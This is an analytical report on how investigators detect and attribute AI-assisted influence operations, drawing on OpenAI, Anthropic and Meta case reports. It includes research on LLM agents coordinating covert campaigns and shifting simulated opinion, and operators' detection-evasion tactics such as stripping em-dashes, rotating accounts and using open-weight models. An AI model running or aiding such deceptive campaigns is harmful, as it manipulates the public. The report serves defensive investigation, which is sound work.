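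| Shared links | The same web address within an hour | Campaigns with a common link: 1.00 | Campaigns without one: no information |
| Synchrony | Posts in the same two-minute windows more often than chance predicts | Near-simultaneous posts: 0.95–0.97 | Posts spread over hours: 0.42–0.54 |
| Similar wording | Many of the same words and word pairs within six hours | Paraphrases that repeat distinctive names: 0.86–0.93 | Very small campaigns: 0.63 |
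| Similar meaning | Closely related content within six hours, in either English or Russian | Busy campaigns: 1.00 | Quiet campaigns: 0.87–0.94 |

The similar-meaning method turns each post into a list of numbers. Posts with similar meanings get similar lists even in different languages, so translation did not hide a campaign. But two news channels covering the same war also publish many similar posts, and in early tests this made large ordinary channels look the most suspicious. Antonakaki and Ioannidis corrected for this by dividing the number of matching pairs by the square root of the product of the two channels' post counts. For example, 100 matches between two channels with 2,000 posts each give 100 ÷ 2,000 = 0.05, while 50 matches between two channels with 200 posts each give 50 ÷ 200 = 0.25. The second pair is more suspicious because its channels share a larger part of their output.

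Because campaign channels are rare, most of the channels the detector flags when looking for a quiet campaign are false alarms, even though its scores look respectable. On average, at most one of the ten most suspicious channels belonged to the campaign. To catch 80% of the channels in the quiet campaign that was hardest to detect, the detector also had to flag 16.6% of the ordinary channels. With ten campaign channels among 195 ordinary ones, that means eight correct alarms and about 32 false ones.

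The detectors also falsely flagged some sides more than others. In that same test, the similar-meaning detector flagged 27% of channels aligned with Iran and its allies, 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels, and no Israeli ones. During the war of June 2025, the similar-wording detector flagged five of the eight Israeli channels. That sample is too small to give a precise rate, but the choice of detector can evidently determine which side appears to be coordinating. Channels that relay the same news agencies or official sources are most likely to be falsely flagged. An investigator who already suspects one side should check the false-alarm rate for that side.

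Ordinary people also act in unison without any plan, which *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) calls organic synchronisation. Thousands of football fans post within a minute of a goal, and members of a trade union may all paste the same message to a minister. Investigators need a pattern that an open campaign or a shared event would not explain. Alethea's bursts of posts, timed to the second, are much harder to explain that way than a popular hashtag is. They also show that some operators in late 2026 still left traces that, in TeleTwin's tests, a campaign could avoid with almost no drawback.

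Account histories are another source of links. OpenAI noted that the Facebook Pages posing as Argentinian news outlets in "Trolling Stone" were all created on 14 or 15 October 2025. Shared creation dates, previous names and administrators can connect Pages whose posts look nothing alike. They can also connect the wrong people, because a dealer who registers accounts in bulk may sell them to unconnected customers, in which case the shared history identifies the dealer. An operator who buys accounts of different ages from several dealers may leave no shared history, so the lack of one is weak evidence that accounts are unconnected.

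### Campaigns run by AI agents

This section has so far mostly assumed that people run the accounts and use AI to write. An AI agent can also decide for itself what to post, whom to follow and what to share. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated social network of 50 such agents. Ten had orders to promote a political candidate and a hashtag, but no human told them how to coordinate. The other 40 played ordinary users, with profiles drawn from real Twitter accounts.

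They still coordinated visibly. When each knew only the common goal, 82% of their shares went to other members of the group. Once they knew who their teammates were, this rose to 96%. Letting them discuss and vote on strategy added little. Their posts scored about 0.9 for similarity, where 1 means identical, compared with about 0.6 for the ordinary agents. Their choices of which posts to share were also two to three times as similar as those of the ordinary agents.

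This suggests that agents weaken the clues that come from copying by hand, such as identical wording, but leave the group's structure exposed. However, the experiment made the agents easier to detect, because all ten promoted one candidate, the 40 others did not, and no one asked the agents to avoid detection. Ten sincere volunteers for that candidate would also sound alike and share each other's posts, and the experiment did not test whether an investigator could tell them from the agents.

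Examining accounts one at a time is unlikely to reveal a campaign. In the simulations in *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable*, each message could plausibly have come from an ordinary user, and the effect appeared only in aggregate. Adding 80 opposing agents increased the share of users against capitalism by 33.2% and the share against abortion by 12.5%. But opinions on a real platform also shift for other reasons, so an overall shift doesn't show that any accounts caused it, or identify which ones did.

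In a second experiment in TeleTwin, Antonakaki and Ioannidis replaced the real Telegram channels with AI agents imitating them and put campaigns into this artificial world. Every detector failed. The similar-meaning method's score dropped to about 0.6 for a type of campaign it had found perfectly in real data. The campaign channels hid among more ordinary posts this time, which explains part of the drop, but the main reason was that the imitation channels all sounded alike. Their typical similarity score was about 40 times that of the real channels.

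Real platforms are still far less uniform than that. But if ordinary users increasingly write with the same few models, a campaign will stand out less even if its operators change nothing. The imitation channels also started repeating the campaign's stories in their own words, and the detector then flagged some of them as members. An investigator could make the same mistake with real people whom a campaign has persuaded. Content cannot distinguish these people from the campaign's members, but account histories or the order in which accounts took up the story might.

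### What happens to language clues

Investigators have long used mistakes in a second language to guess where a writer comes from. A missing article may suggest Russian or Chinese, because neither language has articles. Language models remove many of these mistakes. In *The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces*, Uluslu, Gales and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o to identify the native language of the writers of 450 essays by English learners from nine language backgrounds. It was right 88.9% of the time. After a program corrected only the grammar, it was still right 84.2% of the time, so obvious errors were not the main clue. Odd word choices and habits of argument remained. Accuracy fell to 64.9% when a model corrected the essays more freely, and to 28.7% after a full paraphrase. Random guessing would be right about 11% of the time.

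The mistakes after paraphrasing followed a pattern. In uncertain cases, GPT-4o often gave Spanish as the author's native language, while a second model, Qwen, more often gave Chinese. Uluslu and colleagues suspect that each model associates generic learner English with the group most common in its training data. An investigator who ran a paraphrased post through Qwen might therefore wrongly attribute it to a Chinese speaker. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) found a similar bias in guesses about authors' personal traits. Rewriting weakened the clues without erasing them, and shifted the guesses towards older, male and politically liberal authors.

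Signs of a writer's native language began to fade from English text before ChatGPT. In *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, Utami and Sasano (2026) trained models to identify authors' native languages from the abstracts of academic papers. The better model was right 72.8% of the time for papers up to 2015 and 63.3% for papers from 2023 to 2025. Most of the fall came between those periods, after neural machine translation became widely available, and the later decline was too small to distinguish from chance. Utami and Sasano inferred the authors' languages from names and workplaces, so some of the labels are probably wrong. Still, it was already a mistake to treat fluent English as a sign of a native speaker before language models were common.

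The operators' own language can remain visible in text the model did not polish, especially their prompts. In the case OpenAI named "Silver Lining Playbook", which involved the supposed Hong Kong consulting firm, users wrote as employees of "Nimbus Hub Consulting" and asked ChatGPT for concise, professional English emails. The emails flattered the recipients' experience, offered well-paid but vaguely described consulting work, and tried to move the conversation to a video call. Recipients would have seen good English and a plausible website, and only OpenAI could see that the prompts were written in Simplified Chinese characters.

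OpenAI compared this targeted outreach to the way foreign intelligence services recruit, but could not tell whether the users ever sent the emails. The language clue works the same way in mass campaigns. According to OpenAI, users in a network that attacked American data centres wrote prompts in Simplified Chinese and asked for posts in both English and Chinese. Chinese exporters also write in Chinese and publish in English, so the mismatch becomes suspicious only when the published account claims to belong to, for example, a resident of Ohio.

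Text written outside the model can also carry traces of its origin. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* reports that the operators behind the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank, told ChatGPT to hide signs that they were Russian. But some of the institute's website text appeared to be a machine translation of a Slavic-language speaker's writing, according to Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*. Investigators should therefore read the routine parts of an operation, such as the "About us" page, at least as carefully as its posts.

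### Operation "No Bell"

These clues appear together in the case of the Godsin articles. A ChatGPT user, likely in Russia, wrote long articles and social media posts about African politics. One article argued that the president of Angola should win the Nobel Peace Prize, and the user stated that the aim was to antagonise Donald Trump's team. OpenAI named the operation "No Bell" after this article. Most of the content praised Russia and criticised Ukraine, Britain and the United States, but some dealt with more local issues. Three articles accused the German arms manufacturer Rheinmetall of using a South African subsidiary to get around export controls, and some prompts concerned court cases involving British soldiers in Kenya.

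The user mostly wrote prompts in English, which alone would have revealed little, but sometimes pasted in the supposed manager's feedback in Russian. That feedback is better evidence than a stray Russian word in an article, because the operator had no reason to expect readers to see it. However, many people outside Russia work in Russian, so the feedback is stronger evidence of the team's language than of its location.

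Some of the content went to Facebook Pages that posed as news outlets in South Africa, Ghana, Kenya and Angola. The few Pages that displayed their administrators' locations listed places that included Russia and Ukraine. A Page called "Kenya Watchtower" was originally called "Farmtown5", which suggested to OpenAI that the operators had acquired it from an unrelated supplier. If so, some of the listed administrators might have worked for the supplier, and an investigator would want to know when each of them joined. The name change is good evidence that the Page was not the Kenyan news outlet it claimed to be, since the original name sounds like that of a farming game.

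The long articles did better than the Pages, one of which had about 3,000 followers while three others had almost none. African news websites published the articles, many under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, who had an invented doctorate and a supposed post at the "International Centre for Political and Strategic Studies". His portrait added a link to Russia because it matched a photograph of a St Petersburg law student, which someone had apparently posted on a Russian networking site for lawyers in the 2010s. The student may have had nothing to do with the operation, since people who invent authors often take photographs from strangers. The portrait suggests at most that whoever chose it was browsing Russian websites. Anyone can do that, including someone who wants to frame Russia, so the portrait is a weaker clue than the manager's feedback.

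The user also tried to hide the use of AI. They asked ChatGPT to write like a human journalist and sometimes to leave out em-dashes, the long dashes that many readers take as a sign of AI writing. One article on a Ghanaian news site was garbled because it had lost the dashes from ChatGPT's original and nobody had repaired the sentences. Readers could see that the text was garbled, but only OpenAI could compare it with the original and see what was missing. Given the user's requests, someone most likely removed the dashes deliberately. The website's software could also have dropped them, which an investigator could test by checking whether articles by the site's real journalists had lost theirs too.

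## What AI companies and platforms can see of the operators

The "No Bell" investigation began on Facebook. Meta's *H1 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes 37 accounts and 29 Pages, whose operators had spent about $7,000 on advertising. Meta told OpenAI, which found the ChatGPT user, the prompts and the manager's feedback. Meta could not have read that feedback, and OpenAI could not have traced the payments. What an investigator can prove depends largely on which part of the evidence they hold:

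| Holder | What it can see | What this can establish | What it usually leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | Prompts and their language, drafts, uploaded documents, hours of use, network addresses | That its model produced a text, what the user wanted, sometimes where the user works | Who posted the text and how many people saw it |
| Social platform | Logins, devices, phone numbers, Page administrators, ad payments, links between accounts | That one group controls several accounts, often from which country | Who wrote the text and on whose instructions |
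| Outsiders | Public posts, domain registrations, web archives, public registers | That an author or institution is fake, that websites or accounts belong together | Who is behind them |

### What users reveal to an AI company

An AI company's best evidence about operators is often what they tell the model about themselves, since people who want help with their work generally have to describe it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations in which people used the company's Claude models. One involved three accounts working for Iranian state propaganda bodies. Anthropic blocks access from Iran, so the users connected through VPNs and registered with foreign phone numbers. But they repeatedly named their locations, institutions and roles in conversation, and some of their documents had an institution's branding in the footer.

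Other users reveal less about who they work for. OpenAI judged that the network criticising American data centres was likely run by a social media team at a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. Its users had ChatGPT edit work reports about building believable accounts, keeping spare ones and stopping Facebook from noticing that they were connected. For a second network, which criticised American tariffs, OpenAI relied mostly on the users' vocabulary. They asked for risk assessments of protests and police incidents, and one called the accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated commenters. This language fits China's public security system, but a contractor writing for the police would use it too. OpenAI could not establish which institution the users belonged to.

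A user's other tasks can also help identify who is behind an operation. Anthropic found an account in Kenya that produced tweets in batches of exactly 50, many of them praising the energy minister. The same user promoted retail brands with the same template, word for word, which the political tweets alone would not have revealed. A marketing business would explain both jobs better than a ministry would, although a ministry or a party could have been one of its clients.

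Shared instructions can connect users who otherwise seem unrelated. Anthropic linked several accounts to the People's Mojahedin, an exiled Iranian opposition group, although they shared no account infrastructure and showed no visible coordination. They all used one AI agent platform, where memory files listed banned words, approved sources and ways to avoid detection. Many Iranians abroad share political opinions, but unconnected users are very unlikely to share such detailed instructions.

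The influence-for-hire service described in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) ran more than 100 accounts on X and Facebook for clients in several countries, and these accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones. Claude wrote replies in character and decided whether each persona should like, share, comment on or ignore a particular post. Ignoring a post leaves no trace on a platform, so only the AI company could learn which posts the service had considered and ignored. That would help an investigator work out what the service's clients cared about.

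Even so, Anthropic could not confirm who the clients were. An operator can describe a client's wishes in great detail without typing the client's name. The clients' messages resembled what Anthropic would expect from state-affiliated campaigns, but this is fairly weak evidence of state involvement because a political party or a businessman might want the same things said.

### Matching a log to a post

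To link a user to published text, investigators search online for a passage from the model's log and compare the results with it word for word. They also need to check the dates. If the text was published before the log entry, the user may have pasted in somebody else's work to translate or edit it.

A longer passage is less likely to match by coincidence. Suppose a stranger gives the model the same prompt and has an even chance of getting the same word at each position. The chance of an identical five-word comment is then 1 in 2⁵, or 1 in 32. For a 30-word tweet, it is 1 in 2³⁰, or about one in a billion. Models are more predictable than this in some sentences and less so in others, but a whole tweet almost never matches exactly by coincidence.

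A post containing the text could still be a copy, since anyone can repost a public text. The earliest post is the most informative, unless someone has deleted an earlier one. OpenAI reports that in "Trolling Stone", a Russian-speaking user edited an article on 26 October 2025, and that it appeared the next day under the name of an apparently Spanish-speaking journalist. A stranger could not have copied the edited version before it was published, so whoever published it probably got it from the user or someone close to the user.

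Small changes complicate the search. Another "Trolling Stone" article was almost identical to ChatGPT's version, except that someone had removed the em-dashes. Investigators can allow for such differences. But if an operator paraphrases everything, they have to search for similar meaning instead, which also turns up honest articles about the same event.

Failing to find a match proves little, because the text may have gone into an email or a private group, or the user may never have used it. Anthropic describes a Bangladeshi operation that generated at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories, which the operator turned into audio and video. Anthropic found similar videos on several channels but could not identify all the channels that had published the material. In the case of Russian state media, it found an exact match on Sputnik Africa's X account and confirmed that some Claude-written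 material had gone on air, but it could not tell what share of the outlets' output had passed through Claude.

### Operation "Fish Food"

The seven tweets from a single prompt came from an operation that OpenAI named "Fish Food", because "Rybar" means "fisherman". At least some of the ChatGPT accounts were likely in Russia. The users mostly wrote prompts in Russian and asked for text in several languages, notably Russian, English and Spanish. Some of this text appeared openly under the Rybar brand on Telegram, X and Rybar's main website, and one user made promotional videos for the brand with Sora, OpenAI's video generator. The text and videos are much stronger evidence of a link to Rybar than the Russian prompts are, because few of the millions of people who write in Russian draft Rybar's posts.

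The main user also produced batches of English comments, including the seven tweets, for accounts that declared no link to Rybar. One prompt had produced all six tweets that OpenAI found on X, but their view counts varied widely, so OpenAI concluded that the accounts' follower counts probably mattered more than the use of AI. The log alone would not have shown the difference in views.

More matches appeared on Telegram, where four accounts posted four comments from one batch, and two of these posts quoted the other two. On another occasion, the user gave ChatGPT an article accusing Germany of building an influence network in Moldova and asked for comments about it. The article came from REST Media, an outlet that outside researchers had already linked to Rybar. Three Telegram channels each posted one of the comments with a link to the article.

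These matches leave little doubt that the texts came from this user. But OpenAI could not confirm how they got from ChatGPT to the accounts, and several routes are possible:

- One team wrote the texts and controlled all the accounts.
- Rybar sent the texts to the owners of friendly accounts, who posted them out of sympathy or for money.
- A client bought the texts and posted them through its own accounts.
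- The accounts took the texts from a shared channel, and some of their owners did not know who had written them.

The accounts also appear to have posted material that did not come from OpenAI's models. Independent owners would do that, but so would a single team that wrote some posts by hand or used another model. The quoting on Telegram fits a single team slightly better, because a team might quote its own posts to make them look popular, but friendly channels often quote each other too.

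The user's business plans make the client theory plausible. The services listed for clients included X and Telegram accounts, a network of amplifiers, a bilingual investigative website about Africa and paid articles in French-language media. The user also asked ChatGPT to edit a proposal for what seemed to be an election interference team, apparently in Africa. The most ambitious project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. OpenAI found no activity on the ground in Africa that matched these proposals, so they are evidence that the user wanted to sell such services, but not that anyone bought them.

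X could probably narrow down who ran the six accounts. If the accounts shared devices or logins, one team most likely ran them. If each had a long history on its own device in a different place, separate owners would be more likely. Some of those owners might be real people who agreed with what they posted, and it would be wrong to call their accounts fake.

### What platforms and outsiders add

Platforms usually start from the accounts. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) lists the accounts and Pages Meta removed in twelve networks. Meta identified some use of generative AI in every one, but it found the networks through behaviour, technical traces and links between accounts. Before Hungary's election, for example, Russian operators renamed several dormant Pages at the same time, just before launching their campaign. Some of these Pages had spent months posting real news. Unconnected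 owners would be unlikely to rename their Pages at the same time.

The currency that operators pay in is a mixed clue to who they are. Operators in Russia paid for most of their ads in US dollars, and so did a network in France and Spain, so paying in dollars is very weak evidence of location. A network that Meta attributed to the Pakistani military's public relations wing paid mostly in Pakistani rupees, which is consistent with that attribution but also with a private company in Pakistan. A Chinese network that posed as Taiwanese volunteers used Hong Kong dollars, Chinese yuan and Taiwan dollars. Meta thinks the operators probably chose these currencies to look more legitimate. That explains the Taiwan dollars, but yuan seem an odd choice for supposed Taiwanese volunteers.

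The same network disguised itself by writing in Traditional Chinese characters and connecting through addresses in Taiwan. The supposed Hong Kong consultants neglected to disguise their writing this way and prompted ChatGPT in Simplified characters, but they probably did not expect anyone outside OpenAI to see their prompts.

Careful operators also avoid sharing devices. Meta reports that an Iranian network targeting African countries used proxies, which hide a user's real address much as VPNs do, and "clean" devices with no history to connect them. Meta still found links to people in Iran but does not disclose them. Publishing the links would help the operators avoid the same mistake next time, but without them readers cannot estimate a likelihood ratio and have to trust Meta.

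Outsiders can sometimes find signs of coordination without access to an AI company's records. Anthropic investigated about 70 supposed local news sites. Their owners had registered them from France within ten weeks and hosted them together. On 11 September 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes, which anyone collecting the articles could have noticed. Anthropic could also tie the sites to a single Claude account, and traced the operation to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. It could not confirm who the agency's customers were.

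Outsiders can also check claims with the people and organizations named in them. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that UNICEF denied being a partner of the International Burke Institute, the supposed think tank. Archives help when operators delete their work. The consulting firm's website in "Silver Lining Playbook" is offline, but archived copies still show its homepage and list of supposed staff, which OpenAI compared with LinkedIn profiles.

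The companies differ in how much of their evidence they publish. OpenAI often publishes the matching posts and is fairly careful to identify the steps it could not confirm. Anthropic describes users' files and instructions in more detail and explains how it found each operation. Meta gives exact numbers of accounts, followers and dollars but usually says little about why it names a country. OpenAI's individual cases are the easiest for an outsider to check because a reader can look up the posts, although the matching logs are private.

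Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on Google's Gemini models, its own research and the work of Mandiant, a Google business that investigates hacked organisations. Another edition also covers the misuse of other companies' AI tools. Because Google also owns YouTube, it could in principle match a Gemini prompt to a published video without another company's help.

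### What nobody sees

VPNs are the most common obstacle, but using one is weak evidence of wrongdoing. OpenAI does not allow access from China and Anthropic blocks Iran, so an honest student in either country would need a VPN too. Two accounts that share a VPN address may also be unrelated, because commercial services send many customers through the same address.

Spreading the work over many accounts makes each one look less busy. According to Anthropic, the Bangladeshi operator rotated through 29 Claude accounts, using a program that requested fixed batches of 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image prompts. The operation generated at least 1,500 headlines, which would take at least 100 batches, or an average of three or four per account. Few of these accounts would have stood out by volume, but all of them sent the same unusual request.

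Operators also divide their work among several models. Claude did not generate images, so the Bangladeshi image prompts probably went to another company's model. The user in "No Bell" asked ChatGPT to write image prompts for Gemini. The user also uploaded a picture that Gemini had apparently made and had ChatGPT modify it, and the edited version became the banner of a Facebook Page about Kenya. Google would have had the original, OpenAI the edit and Meta the published banner.

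AI companies can see even less when an operator runs an open-weight model on their own computer, because no company has a log to search. The Chinese user's status reports mentioned locally run DeepSeek and Qwen models. OpenAI also found an account on the Japanese art site Pixiv with five cartoons that attacked Sanae Takaichi, four of them labelled as AI-generated. OpenAI could say only that the cartoons did not appear to come from its own models. If every large AI company searched its logs and found nothing, an open-weight model would be the most likely source, but one company's search cannot show that.

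Someone who runs a model privately will not appear in AI companies' reports, so the reports over-represent people who are careless or who see little risk in using an American service. A refusal or a ban can also push an operator towards another model. The user behind the campaign against Takaichi came back to have a report edited, which is the only reason OpenAI learned that the campaign had apparently gone ahead. OpenAI could not explain why other Chinese operators used American models to criticise American AI when they had Chinese models available.

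Nobody knows how much activity escapes notice altogether. One rough approach is to compare two companies' lists, much as biologists estimate a fish population by marking one catch and counting how many marked fish turn up in the next:

**operations on list A × operations on list B ÷ operations on both = estimated total**

Anthropic described nine operations and Meta twelve, over roughly similar periods. No operation is clearly on both lists, although each list includes a Russian campaign that supported the government of the Central African Republic. If those campaigns were the same operation, the estimated total would be 9 × 12 ÷ 1 = 108 operations. If they were different, the formula gives no upper limit.

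The figure of 108 is not reliable, because the method assumes that an operation's chance of being on one list is independent of its chance of being on the other. An operation that uses Claude but posts only on X cannot appear in Meta's report, which reduces the overlap and makes the estimate too high. Leads shared between the companies increase the overlap and make the estimate too low. Operations that use open-weight models and small platforms would not appear on either list. Still, the lists hardly overlap, so it would be a mistake to treat either company's count as the total number of operations.

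Similar gaps exist within single operations. If the Chinese user's account of hundreds of staff is accurate, OpenAI saw the work of only one of them. All twelve of the networks Meta reported used AI, but Meta credits an AI company with the lead in only one case. Other AI companies may have banned some of the remaining operators without publishing anything, or may never have noticed them.

### How leads travel

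The one case was the Burke Institute. After receiving information from OpenAI, Meta found 24 accounts and Pages, about $6,400 in ad spending, and Instagram videos in which nonexistent analysts spoke to the camera. The operators had paid for the ads mostly in US dollars, euros and Guatemalan quetzales. The payments in quetzales, which OpenAI could not have found in its own logs, are puzzling for a Russian network that mainly targeted France. They might mean someone bought or rented an advertising account from Guatemala, which would make the seller another person to trace.

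AI companies also share leads, because someone banned by one can open an account with another. Anthropic found the Kenyan tweet writer after OpenAI warned it about users who had returned to ChatGPT after a ban. Another of Anthropic's nine cases began with a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a research project that tracks the Russian mercenary group. Anthropic found the other seven through its own detection and investigations.

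A lead sometimes connects more than two companies. Meta's *Q1 2025 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025) describes an investigation that began with information from Google. Meta then found links to Storm-2035, an Iranian operation that OpenAI and Microsoft had both reported on in August 2024. Each company had seen part of the activity on its own services, and Meta could connect these parts only because the other companies had shared or published what they knew.

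When nobody shares a lead, an operation can grow on one service before another notices it. Meta found 294 Instagram accounts in an Iranian network that it believes had been active on X since 2024. Meta caught the network before it built a real audience on Instagram, but an earlier warning might have let Meta search for the personas by name. It is unclear whether anyone at X had recognised the personas. After the removal, the operators quickly returned with simpler accounts that mostly posted comments.

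Removing accounts can also destroy evidence that another company needs. If a platform deletes a post before an AI company searches for it, the AI company may wrongly conclude that nobody published the text. The Chinese user claimed that platforms had removed almost 200 of the accounts in the campaign against Takaichi within days, which may be why OpenAI found so few posts. Meta gives vetted researchers access to an archive of formerly public material from networks it has removed. An AI company that can't match a log to any published posts should be able to search such an archive too.

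Companies also need to be careful about what they include in a lead they share, because people tend to hold on to the first label they are given. Meta says it investigates leads independently. The sender could make that easier by sharing the account names and posts first and withholding its opinion about their origin until the recipient has formed its own.

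## Testing whether the evidence was planted or inflated

An AI company's best evidence is often what operators write about their own work, but people lie about their work. Operators may exaggerate to please a manager or win a client. If they suspect that investigators are reading, they may write to mislead them. Even true statements can mislead. *Countering Foreign Denial and Deception*, an article from the CIA, counts "true but tailored information" as deception if someone feeds it to analysts to influence their judgment.

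### The analysts' checklist

Intelligence analysts have a checklist for such doubts. Heuer and Randolph Pherson, another former intelligence analyst, published it in their handbook *Structured Analytic Techniques for Intelligence Analysis* (2010). *Notes on Structured Analytic Techniques for Intelligence Analysis* (2021) reproduces long extracts from that handbook. Pherson's own *Handbook of Analytic Tools and Techniques* also contains the checklist.

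Heuer and Pherson begin with when to worry. Some of their warning signs concern the source: the possible deceiver has a record of deception, the source's credentials are doubtful, or the information arrives just when somebody has a lot to gain or lose. Others concern the analysis, which may depend on a single item, or may have to abandon a key assumption if the item is true. Analysts should also worry if the information would make their client spend heavily, or if the deceiver may be able to see how they react to it. The checklist itself has four groups of questions:

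| Group | What the analyst asks |
|---|---|
| Motive, opportunity and means (MOM) | What would the deceiver gain? Through which channels could they feed us information, at what risk and what cost? Could they see whether it worked? |
| Past opposition practices (POP) | Has this opponent deceived before, and does this case fit the pattern? If not, is there another precedent, or have circumstances changed? |
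| Manipulability of sources (MOSES) | Could the opponent control the source? Does the source know this first-hand? How good is its record? |
| Evaluation of evidence (EVE) | Has anyone checked the whole chain, including translations? Do other kinds of sources agree? Is anything missing that we would expect to see? |

The checklist has no score, and the first two groups of questions rarely establish by themselves whether a document is genuine. Russia, China and Iran all have motives to deceive and have done so before, so an investigator would answer "yes" whether or not the document was genuine. Those answers belong in the prior odds and help the investigator decide how much checking the document deserves. The questions about sources and evidence are more useful for judging whether it is false.

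### "Cyber special operations"

The ChatGPT user who wanted to discredit Sanae Takaichi is a good test of the checklist, because OpenAI learned so much from one person. OpenAI describes the user as associated with Chinese law enforcement but does not explain how it knows. The user mainly asked ChatGPT to polish periodic status reports on "cyber special operations", a term for covert campaigns against critics of the Chinese Communist Party at home and abroad.

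In mid-October 2025, after Takaichi had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia, the user asked for help with a plan that had six parts:

- posting and amplifying negative comments about her;
- attacking her position on immigration, partly through complaints to Japanese politicians from fake email accounts that posed as foreign residents;
- stirring up complaints about the cost of living, with fake accounts and real Japanese internet users;
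- accusing her of far-right leanings;
- directing anger at American tariffs, to distract from Japan's relations with China;
- spreading positive comments about life in Inner Mongolia.

ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user brought back a status report that covered the first five topics but left out Inner Mongolia. It listed hashtags, including one meaning "right-wing symbiont", and claimed the campaign had asked Japanese influencers for support.

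Other status reports described a much larger effort. The user claimed that 300 operators worked on influence operations in their province alone and that other provinces had similar teams. Across the country, operators supposedly used thousands of accounts on more than 300 foreign platforms and over 100 tactics, some of them offline. In one case, according to the user, operators posed as US immigration officials and warned a dissident that their public statements had broken the law.

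Several of Heuer and Pherson's warning signs are present. According to CyberScoop's *Chinese group's ChatGPT use reveals worldwide harassment campaign against critics*, the evidence comes from a single account. Accepting the user's figures means believing that Chinese influence operations are far larger than the visible posts suggest. Because OpenAI publishes its findings, anyone who planted the story could read how it was received.

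### Who could have planted it

A rival government or an opponent of the Communist Party might plant such a story to make China look menacing. A Chinese agency might also do so to frighten dissidents abroad, who might post less if they believed that hundreds of officers were watching them. Anyone who can get a ChatGPT account could plant the story, and they would mainly risk a ban.

Forging this evidence would take more work, because the forger would have to keep a detailed story consistent across many status reports and create online activity to match. They would also need OpenAI to notice one account among many millions. Asking for help with a smear campaign against a foreign politician might get the account noticed, but a forger seeking attention could have done that without all the routine editing.

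China's past practices fit the user's story well. In 2023, the US Justice Department accused Chinese police officers of using fake accounts to harass dissidents abroad, hacking into livestreams, and trying to recruit influencers. Meta had also attributed Spamouflage, a long-running Chinese influence operation, to people associated with Chinese law enforcement. These cases involved harassing critics and deceiving the public, but neither involved planting false records with an AI company. Both were also public, so a forger could have modeled the story on them.

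The user would have learned of events in other provinces through colleagues or official summaries, and anyone in that chain could have exaggerated the story. For example, the user quoted a security official as saying that operators had forged documents from a US county court to get a social media account taken down. The official admitted that the attempt was never completed. Heuer and Pherson advise analysts to examine such sub-sources because they can matter more than the source itself.

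In *A Chinese official's use of ChatGPT accidentally revealed a global intimidation operation*, Lyngaas reports that OpenAI compared the user's habits to keeping a diary. That comparison makes the material sound more candid than it probably was. The author of a status report, unlike most diarists, usually has to impress a superior who decides on budgets and promotions. ChatGPT may also have inflated the claims, since a model asked to polish a draft can turn a vague claim into a firm one. An investigator should therefore quote the user's draft rather than ChatGPT's version.

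### What OpenAI checked outside the log

OpenAI searched the open web for traces of what the user described. How much a match is worth depends on whether an outsider could have known the same thing:

| The user's claim | What OpenAI found | Could an outsider have known? |
|---|---|---|
| The campaign against Takaichi launched a set of hashtags | One of them, with matching memes, on X, Pixiv and Blogspot from late October 2025 | Unlikely, because hardly anyone used it |
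| Teams built a site exposing over 20 dissidents, called a "pro-Japan exhibition hall" | A website with exactly that phrase in its logo | Yes, OpenAI had exposed the site in May 2024 |
| Operators spread a false report that the dissident Jie Lijian had died | A 2023 Voice of America article about the hoax, and an X account called "Jie Lijian Funeral Committee" | Yes, from the article |
| Operators got the dissident Hui Bo's X account restricted and created lookalikes | The account was restricted, and lookalikes appeared in searches | Yes, by looking at X |
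| Teams impersonated dissidents on Bluesky | Five accounts resembling Hui Bo, all created on 5 December 2024 | Possibly, by searching Bluesky |
| 300 operators worked in one province | No outside confirmation | – |
| Operators posed as US immigration officials | No outside confirmation | – |

The hashtag is the best of these matches, and later posts strengthened it. In November, OpenAI found accounts posting the same memes with a slightly different hashtag that meant the same thing in more natural Japanese. One YouTube channel used both hashtags for versions of the same video. The most likely explanation is that one team noticed its mistake and corrected it.

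OpenAI also found an X account that posted five tweets with the original hashtag on 19 November. Its only earlier activity was in January, when it posted nine replies to a tweet by the dissident known as Teacher Li. The replies insulted him and Safeguard Defenders, a human rights group that the user separately named as a target. A forger who invented the campaign in October would have had to buy this account or start preparing at least nine months earlier.

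The older matches are weaker evidence because someone who had read OpenAI's 2024 findings and the Voice of America article could have described both operations without taking part in either. An insider could also have claimed credit for another unit's work. In addition, OpenAI could not confirm that anyone filed abusive complaints about Hui Bo, or that such complaints caused the restriction on his account.

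OpenAI describes the claims it could match but doesn't say how many it searched for without success. Six matches would be impressive out of eight attempts but not out of 60. A fair count would leave out claims that nobody could check online, such as private threats.

The most obvious gap is that the posts had almost no audience. None of the YouTube videos had more than four views by 28 November, the most popular meme on Pixiv had 108, and the tweets typically had no engagement. The user reported that almost 200 accounts were removed early, which may explain part of this. X and the other platforms could check that claim against their records. If they did remove about that many accounts in late October, login and device data might also show whether the accounts belonged to police in China or to somebody pretending to be them.

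### Accurate, inflated or planted

Accurate status reports should include failures, and these do. The user recorded that one unit had made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms, and that fewer than 150 of those posts received over 300 shares or comments, a success rate below 0.3% by a fairly modest standard. Someone trying to impress a superior would have had reason to leave this out. The lost accounts and the unfinished court forgery also look like honest reporting, although officials who want a bigger budget sometimes stress their difficulties.

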